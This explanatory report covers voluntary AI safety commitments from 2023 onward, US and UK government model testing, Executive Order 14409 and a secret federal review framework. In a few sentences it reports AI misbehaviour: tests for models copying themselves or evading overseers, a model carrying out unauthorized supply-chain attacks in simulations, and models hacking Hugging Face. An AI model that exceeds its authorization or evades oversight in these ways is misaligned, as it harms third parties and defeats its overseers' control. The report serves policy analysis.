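# Voluntary AI Company Commitments on Safety Testing and Security as Government Policy

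## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and how does it differ from a law?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise that an AI company makes to a government, usually to test its models for dangerous abilities or to guard them against theft. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty of its own. If a law required the same things, a regulator or a court could enforce them, and the company could not withdraw.

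Governments have relied largely on promises of this kind since 2023. The United States, where most of the companies that made them are based, still does. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary early government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. On September 29 he and six companies signed a one-page accord. He signed a separate order about terminology the same day, which *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls the June order a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a briefing for members of Congress, instead stresses that the government still works through voluntary evaluations,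 partnerships with industry and powers that agencies already have. Both readings are accurate, because the administration came to want a closer look at new models before their release but still declined to require anyone to provide it.

### What companies promise to test and to protect

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances. That is tolerable in a voluntary commitment but awkward in a law, because a company has to be able to tell whether a legal duty applies to it. Order 14409 uses a narrower category, the covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong in it, using a classified threshold of cyber capability.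 A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping a chemist make a nerve agent would not be covered.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before the developer releases it. Safeguards prevent users from accessing dangerous capabilities, and they include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. To find out the worst a model can do, testers need a version with the safeguards off. Developers frequently supply one, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Testers also need the version customers will receive if they want to know whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

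Governments worry about a few kinds of AI capability. Cyber tests measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, alone or with a human attacker. Biological and chemical tests measure how much it would help someone trying to build a weapon. Loss-of-control tests examine whether a model working with little supervision can copy itself, manipulate people or evade its overseers. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) covers two years of British government testing in these areas, as well as safeguards and influence on human opinion.

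The American list is shorter. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the focus of US testing as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" could include loss of control, but NIST does not name it. This omission matters more than it would have a few years ago, because in September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than the company's previous models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, which is a cyber capability, and carrying them out without authorization is also a control problem.

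Security commitments cover a company's internal assets, above all the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's filters and account bans. Companies therefore also promise to secure the internal networks, code and staff accounts through which an intruder or a disloyal employee could reach the weights.

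Testing and security can conflict, because every outside tester is another party with access. Order 14409 makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Even so, the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Two government bodies do much of this testing. One is CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST now calls it CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

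The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading AI models before and after launch. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

### A ladder of instruments

A government that wants an AI model tested or its weights protected has five main instruments. The table shows how each works in the United States.

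| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The company, in reputation only | The company, or an assessor it picks | Bad publicity; no penalty of its own | The company |
| Signed testing agreement | The company and the testing body, on agreed terms | The testing body, for models it receives | Strained or lost cooperation; no announced fine | Either side, by renegotiating or leaving |
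| Executive order | Federal officials and agencies | The White House; courts, if someone can sue | Discipline inside government; a court may block the action | The president or a successor; often Congress |
| Agency rule | Companies, within powers that a statute gives the agency | The agency | Penalties that the statute provides | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; courts |
| Statute | Anyone whom the legislature names | The agency or prosecutor whom the law names | Fines, court orders or other penalties in the law | The legislature, by a new law; courts, if it is unconstitutional |

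Voluntary pledges are easier to collect than to check. FedScoop reported that 16 companies had made the US government's voluntary safety commitments by August 2024, when the first testing agreements followed. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. A pledge can still have legal consequences, because general rules against deceiving customers or investors can apply to false public statements. However, a regulator using those rules would have to prove deception, not just that the company broke its promise.

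Under a signed testing agreement, a government body checks a company's models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, under which the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that nobody outside the companies and the government had used.

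This access goes beyond what a pledge alone provides, but it does not include the power to stop a release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" as a result of the work and mentions no penalty for a company that withholds a model from testing. The public may also learn little from the results, because the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the policy's limits: "we're not going to regulate it."

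An agency rule is ordinarily the lowest-ranking legal instrument the government can use to bind an unwilling company. To issue one, an agency needs a statute that gives it power over the subject, and it must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually requires it to publish a draft, take comments and explain the final version. Companies can challenge the rule in court. The "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defense that Trump calls for in Order 14409 are not rules of this kind, since they bind civilian federal agencies, not AI developers.

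A statute is a law passed by a legislature. At the federal level, both houses of Congress must approve it, and the president must sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. States also pass statutes, and New York and California have both enacted laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal to do this temporarily. A federal statute can add duties for companies, remove duties that states have imposed, or do both.

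CAISI itself shows how much of the American system rests on arrangements weaker than law. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Because no law established the center at that point, an administration could rename it and give it new priorities without asking Congress, and the Trump administration has done both.

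### Why an executive order stops at the agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mainly to the executive branch. An act of Congress is law for everyone it covers. The Congressional Research Service (2001), drawing on a 1957 House committee study, explains that executive orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly".

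The reason is that the president heads the executive branch, so he can tell its departments how to use their staff, money and existing powers, but he has no general power to make law for everyone else. A requirement in an order has legal force only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014) explains. Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier developers to submit their models for testing before release, and a president cannot create that duty just by writing it into an order.

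In September 2026, for example, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents. The Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left existing laws unchanged. The order also did not require companies to adopt the new term. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still wrote "AI".

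Order 14409 follows the same pattern. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns deadlines and duties to officials such as the treasury secretary and the director of the NSA, while it describes developers as parties who "would be able to" offer access. Under one clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer that declines to take part violates no duty under the order, and the Congressional Research Service lists refusals by major developers as a possible gap in the order.

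An executive order can apply directly to companies when Congress has already given the president the necessary power. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, gives the example of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials for national defense. Trump's April 2020 order used this power to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. How far existing statutes apply to AI is a current and unresolved question, since the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

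Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. Trump gave agencies 30 or 60 days for most of the tasks in Order 14409, a pace that Congress rarely matches. But President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than fifteen months before Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. He could not have repealed a statute without another act of Congress.

More binding measures do not always last longer, though. The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI built on Biden's order and outlived it, because the new administration chose to renegotiate them and both companies agreed. Voluntary arrangements can last for years while the parties find them useful, but any party that stops finding them useful is free to leave.

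### Three disputes

The most factual dispute is about whether companies keep their promises. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, and some pledges are worded so loosely that a company and a critic can disagree about whether the same conduct broke them.

People also disagree about who should act. Companies know their models best but have the most to gain from lenient terms. A president can act within weeks but needs the companies' consent or a power that Congress has already granted. Congress can impose lasting duties but has been slow to do so. Some states have passed their own laws, but federal law may preempt them.

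The last dispute is over whether legislation can wait. Some policymakers would first use agreements and executive action to address near-term threats, such as AI-aided cyberattacks that could come within months, and leave lasting legislation for later. Critics reply that companies cooperate partly because they expect a binding law if they do not, and that delaying legislation therefore weakens the agreements the government relies on in the meantime.

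## What did AI companies promise governments in 2023 and 2024?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of AI safety promises to a government on July 21, 2023. The Biden administration published the eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Ten months later, sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul, promising to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits.

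### The White House commitments, item by item

1. Companies test major new models, using both their own staff and outside experts. The method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find out what harm it can do. They look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, bias, and whether a model can copy itself.
2. Companies work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. To do this they set up or join a forum that develops common standards.
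3. Companies protect the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. Only staff who need the weights for their jobs get access, the weights stay in a secure environment, and the company runs a program to detect insider threats.
4. Companies reward outsiders who responsibly report flaws, including unsafe behavior, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Companies develop watermarks or similar markers so that users can recognize AI-generated audio and images. Text is not included, and neither are the default voices of AI assistants.
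6. Companies publish a report with each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. They may leave out details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.
7. Companies prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to children.
8. Companies build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

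The last two items are so general that a company could hardly break them. The third is more concrete, but it requires only the protection that a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security could meet it without improving. It also allows a company to publish its weights deliberately, as Meta does with its Llama models. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the commitments. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that they lacked details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

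A more serious gap is that the companies promised to test for dangerous capabilities and publish results, but not to act on them. A company could find that its model helped novices build weapons, report this in general terms, release the model anyway and still keep all eight promises. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies have a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but the commitments do not include that duty. The companies also did not promise to give governments access to models before release.

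The commitments are also narrow in scope. Those that mention particular models apply only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A new model that only equaled GPT-4 fell outside the promises on testing and reporting. The word "current" is also ambiguous. It could mean July 2023, in which case nearly every flagship model since then has been in scope. But if the frontier moves with each release, the commitments would never require a company that stayed slightly behind the leader to test its models.

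Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the promises as "an important bridge to government action". Few of these companies were likely to overtake GPT-4, so under the July scope most would have promised little. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to any model more powerful than the company's own best one, but it has more qualifiers. Testers need to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and companies share information only as far as their contracts allow.

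Apple became the sixteenth signatory on July 26, 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). By then Biden had issued an executive order based on the commitments, and the companies had made a second set of promises abroad.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

British officials came closer to addressing what a company should do when a test goes badly. In September 2023 the technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas for these policies, starting with "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as a company's models become more capable. The companies published their policies on October 27, and several were already using capability scaling, according to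 the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Anthropic, for example, had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on November 1 and 2. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes the outcome cautiously, saying that participants "recognised the importance of" governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. But in the chair's summary of the whole summit, the UK government (2023) wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of those models before release.

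Within six months it was clear that the two descriptions were not equivalent. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four developers that had agreed to open their systems had not yet given Britain's testing institute pre-release access (recounted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). The testing statement neither defined access nor set a date for it, so it would have been hard to show that any of the developers had broken a specific promise.

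Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, where companies agreed to a more detailed text, the two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of its sixteen signatories had already joined the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and Elon Musk's xAI.

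The main commitment in the Seoul text is that each company will write its own safety framework. In it, the company sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. The company explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and describes the safeguards and security controls it will use to stay below them. It also says what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

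| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, against a list of risks | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training; red-teaming for severe risks |
| Security | Limited access to unreleased weights, secure storage, insider-threat detection | The same aim for unreleased weights; the framework also explains which security controls keep risks below the thresholds |
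| Disclosure | A public report with each significant new model | A public safety framework and information on how the company applies it, with exceptions for sensitive material |
| Stopping rule | None | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's thresholds |
| Deadline | None; the commitments took effect at once | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

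The Seoul signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House practices in almost the same words. They closed part of the gap in scope by defining frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company whose model only equals the leader's is covered.

### How the wording leaves room

Both texts rely on the verb "intend". In the White House version, "Companies intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect" until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. A company that withdrew in 2025 could truthfully say that in 2023 it had intended to stay. There is no notice period or procedure for leaving.

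In the Seoul version, companies set out "explicit processes they intend to follow" when a model reaches a threshold. Read literally, this only requires a company to publish a plan, so the company could later depart from that plan without breaking this commitment. Other parts of the text are firmer. The signatories also promised to adhere to their commitments and to assign enough staff and money to the task, and the stopping rule does not use the word "intend".

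Even so, the stopping rule depends on the company's own judgment at every step. Suppose a company sets its threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent, and tests show that a new model can do this. The company adds filters, concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold, and releases the model. If that conclusion is wrong, the company has arguably still kept its word. It could also raise the threshold before the release, since the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The text allows for outside evaluators and advice from home governments, but only "as appropriate".

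The frameworks are still useful because once a company has published a threshold, outsiders can compare its conduct with its own words and ask why it changed the threshold. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In the same press release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security had similarly called the White House commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules, according to the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading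 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The easiest Seoul commitment to verify is publishing a framework. Four companies joined the commitments just before the Paris summit, and twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu among the companies that had not yet published one.

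### Codes from Canada, the G7 and China

The Government of Canada (2023) issued a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. It sets separate tasks for the developers of a system and the organizations that manage its operation. Developers of systems for public use commit to "multiple lines of defence", including third-party audits before release, and to publishing a description of their training data. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text contains a firm promise of an outside audit. The weakness of Canada's code is that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have not signed it. The 46 signatories include Cohere and IBM, along with banks, telecom companies and research institutes.

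The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, followed in October 2023 with its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Governments wrote the code's eleven actions as "voluntary guidance" that companies "should" follow, whether or not they have signed anything. Many passages closely resemble the White House commitments. The G7 extended the security measures from model weights to algorithms, servers and datasets, and added protections for personal data and intellectual property. It also named further dangers, such as models that train other models and single events that set off a chain reaction across a city or an industry.

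The G7 governments also promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organizations follow the code. This led to a standard form for reporting on compliance, which the other texts lack. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the reporting system, which it launched on February 7, 2025, and publishes the submitted reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Companies still describe their own practices in these reports, but anyone can compare their answers.

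In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance (2024). They promised to red-team models before release, set up safety teams and disclose their models' limitations. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds enough overlap with the Seoul commitments to suggest direct inspiration. The Chinese companies went further on data and infrastructure security. They also promised appropriate safety measures for open-source releases, which matter more in China because many of its best models are open. They agreed to define "realistic" baselines for risk but did not promise to stop at a threshold.

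The alliance's 2024 pledge is formally industry self-regulation, not a promise to the state, but the difference is small in practice because the alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Singer notes that an earlier pledge from the alliance provided the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a company might reasonably treat the 2024 text as a preview of the law. In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety organizations, published a revised version, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*. It adds commitments to assess how people could misuse AI in high-risk settings, which the original largely omitted, and to cooperate internationally.

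### The summits of 2025 and 2026

The Seoul frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, which mainly brought new signatories rather than new promises. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul text a few days before the summit.

A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Indian and global developers endorsed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they agreed to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures, which has some bearing on safety because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But the companies added nothing on thresholds,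 model weights or dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told Nolan that people in the corridors had urgently discussed risks from child safety to loss of control, but that the official outcome included none of this. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a wider shift in the international agenda from safety toward adoption and development.

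### Which promises still stand

None of these texts has an expiry date, and no government or group of signatories has announced the end of any of them. The G7 code is the most active. The OECD (2026) launched a second version of its reporting system in June and invited companies to submit reports by September 1. The Seoul text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), remains on the government's website, and its last recorded change was the addition of new signatories in February 2025. Canada's code was also still online in June 2026. The Chinese commitments continue in their 2025 version.

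The White House commitments are in the weakest position, because the administration that collected them has left office and their text is now in an archive labeled "frozen in time". By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed them from its website. Its co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic still had a page on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments in general.

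The companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Whether that has happened depends on which regulations count. Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models, so at the federal level the companies' stated intention still holds. But the White House did not specify whose regulations would replace the commitments. A company could argue that California's frontier model law, or the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, already meets that standard and has released it from at least some of the commitments. The commitments include no provision for who interprets them, so nobody has the authority to settle that argument.

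## How does voluntary government testing of new models work?

When government testing is voluntary, the developer decides which AI model to hand over, when, and with which safeguards. In the United States, CAISI has tested models since 2024 under agreements with individual companies. In June 2026, Order 14409 added a separate process, mostly under security agencies, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, but it regularly publishes its findings about named models.

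### The testing agreements

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda the two companies signed in August 2024 are not legally binding. The memoranda give the institute access to new models before and after release, and provide for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. NIST announced that the institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Access after release matters because companies keep changing a model's safeguards and users keep looking for ways around them.

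The American and British institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 that December, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, NIST said that evaluators from across the government can take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI convenes this interagency group of national security specialists. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where a weapons expert can check a model's answers against secret information without showing that information to the company.

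The results therefore go to the developer and a group of federal officials, and the public sees only what they choose to release. This makes CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 hard to interpret. An evaluation could be a few days of questions on one subject or several weeks of attacks on a model's safeguards, and NIST did not break down the total by company, model or type of risk in its announcement.

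Britain's AI Security Institute has similar agreements. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, and it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as NIST's agreement with the company, covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. The institute reported that it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. CAISI reports its total in evaluations rather than systems, so the two figures do not show which body has done more.

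### Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to set up a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The section first calls for a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of those capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for building it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, although CAISI had already had agreements with developers for nearly two years.

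The director of the NSA then decides what level of capability makes a model a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while still building it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order says companies may use the benchmark to assess their own models, which would let them find out early whether a model qualifies. However, the order does not guarantee this, since officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

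If a model qualifies, developers can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date they "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Trusted partners are outside organizations that get a model early, and the word "other" suggests that the government counts as one too. The order mentions critical infrastructure in particular. An electricity company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers had an equally good tool.

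Under the order, the 30 days run before a company releases a model to selected outside users, but news reports often describe them as running before public release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* both make this mistake. Suppose a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on March 1 and to the public on April 15. Under the order, government access could start on January 30, a month before the banks get the model. If the 30 days ran before public release, access would start on March 16, two weeks after the banks got it.

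The 30-day window is also a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. If a developer skipped the partner stage, there would be no clear date to count from. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and the shorter window was one of the few changes in the final text. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony for the earlier draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it.

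In the last step, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. This helps the government get strong defensive tools to hospitals and utilities that a company might overlook. It also gives officials a say in which firms can use the best model weeks before their competitors. That is hard to reconcile with the *Fact Sheet*'s statement that the administration does not pick "winners and losers".

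The clause against mandatory licensing at the end of Section 3 limits only what officials can do under that section. Within weeks of the order, the administration used export controls, a different power, against two of Anthropic's models.

### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical details to a voluntary framework, which officials had to design by August 1. By early July they were negotiating release standards with companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that at the end of July it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary.

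On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been finished by the deadline, but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day Semafor reported that these companies had not seen the details of the framework officials were about to present. Both reports can be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. Officials presented the framework on August 4 at a White House meeting with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

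Reporters have since learned part of the framework's contents from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials want models that are nearly ready to launch rather than snapshots from partway through training. Several parts of the administration will share the review.

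During the review, submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff. The restriction could matter a great deal because companies often use a new model internally for some time before they sell it, and earlier proposals for governing AI largely overlooked that period. But a company that relies on its newest model for its own research would lose a lot by going a month without it, and under a voluntary scheme it could avoid that loss by not submitting the model.

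The order covers models based on their cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed weights, so the exclusion of open models did not come from it. The exclusion leaves out the models for which early testing would be most useful, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. If testers find a problem in a closed model after release, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

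### The dispute over secrecy

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling". Forlini reports that he objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Secrecy is a problem here because publicity is the main thing that holds a company to a voluntary promise. If outsiders do not know what a company has agreed to do, they cannot notice when it stops.

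Smaller labs and developers of open models have a commercial objection to the framework. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it, although Forlini reports that several smaller firms also came to the White House that day. Some companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model, and they worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Others point out that developers outside the framework face fewer obstacles and could catch up with the leaders. Which effect is stronger will depend on how many buyers treat a government review as an endorsement, and there is little evidence on that so far.

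The White House replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. On publication, an official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order classifies the benchmarking process, and there is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to score just below a known threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But the order does not classify the framework, and this reason does not extend to the framework's procedures, such as whom a company should contact, how long a review takes and who may see the model.

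Critics with opposing views on AI policy have faulted the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had done. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the testing in public view. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before its closed-door meeting with AI companies to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

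The administration did not change its position over the following months. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication in early September. The framework had no standard for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, even though OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies were also still asking how to contact the government and how to tell whether a model was covered. One source summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". The White House said only that it was continuing to work with industry on implementation.

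The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. There is no sign that the White House has released it since. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which would threaten the British institute's access. OpenAI gave British testers an unreleased model in November, so the framework has not prevented all such sharing.

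### GPT-5.6 from government access to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework was finished. In late June 2026, at the government's request, the company limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners. Officials approved access case by case, 高 reports. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the model's general release on July 9, according to Forlini. That was a little over five weeks after Trump signed the order and more than three weeks before the framework was due.

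This sequence broadly follows the order, with government involvement first, then trusted partners, then the public. But officials had more control than the order describes. The order says the developer and the government choose partners together, whereas case-by-case approval lets officials reject a customer. Neither Forlini nor 高 reports what the government's tests found, how long they took or whether OpenAI changed the model because of them. Outsiders therefore know that the government delayed wider access, but can't tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

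OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but the administration had just taken two Anthropic models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the result to Yicai as a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

In a second example, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber before release. This is the company's own account, and it does not show that officials completed a review or were satisfied with the result.

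### A test that harmed outsiders

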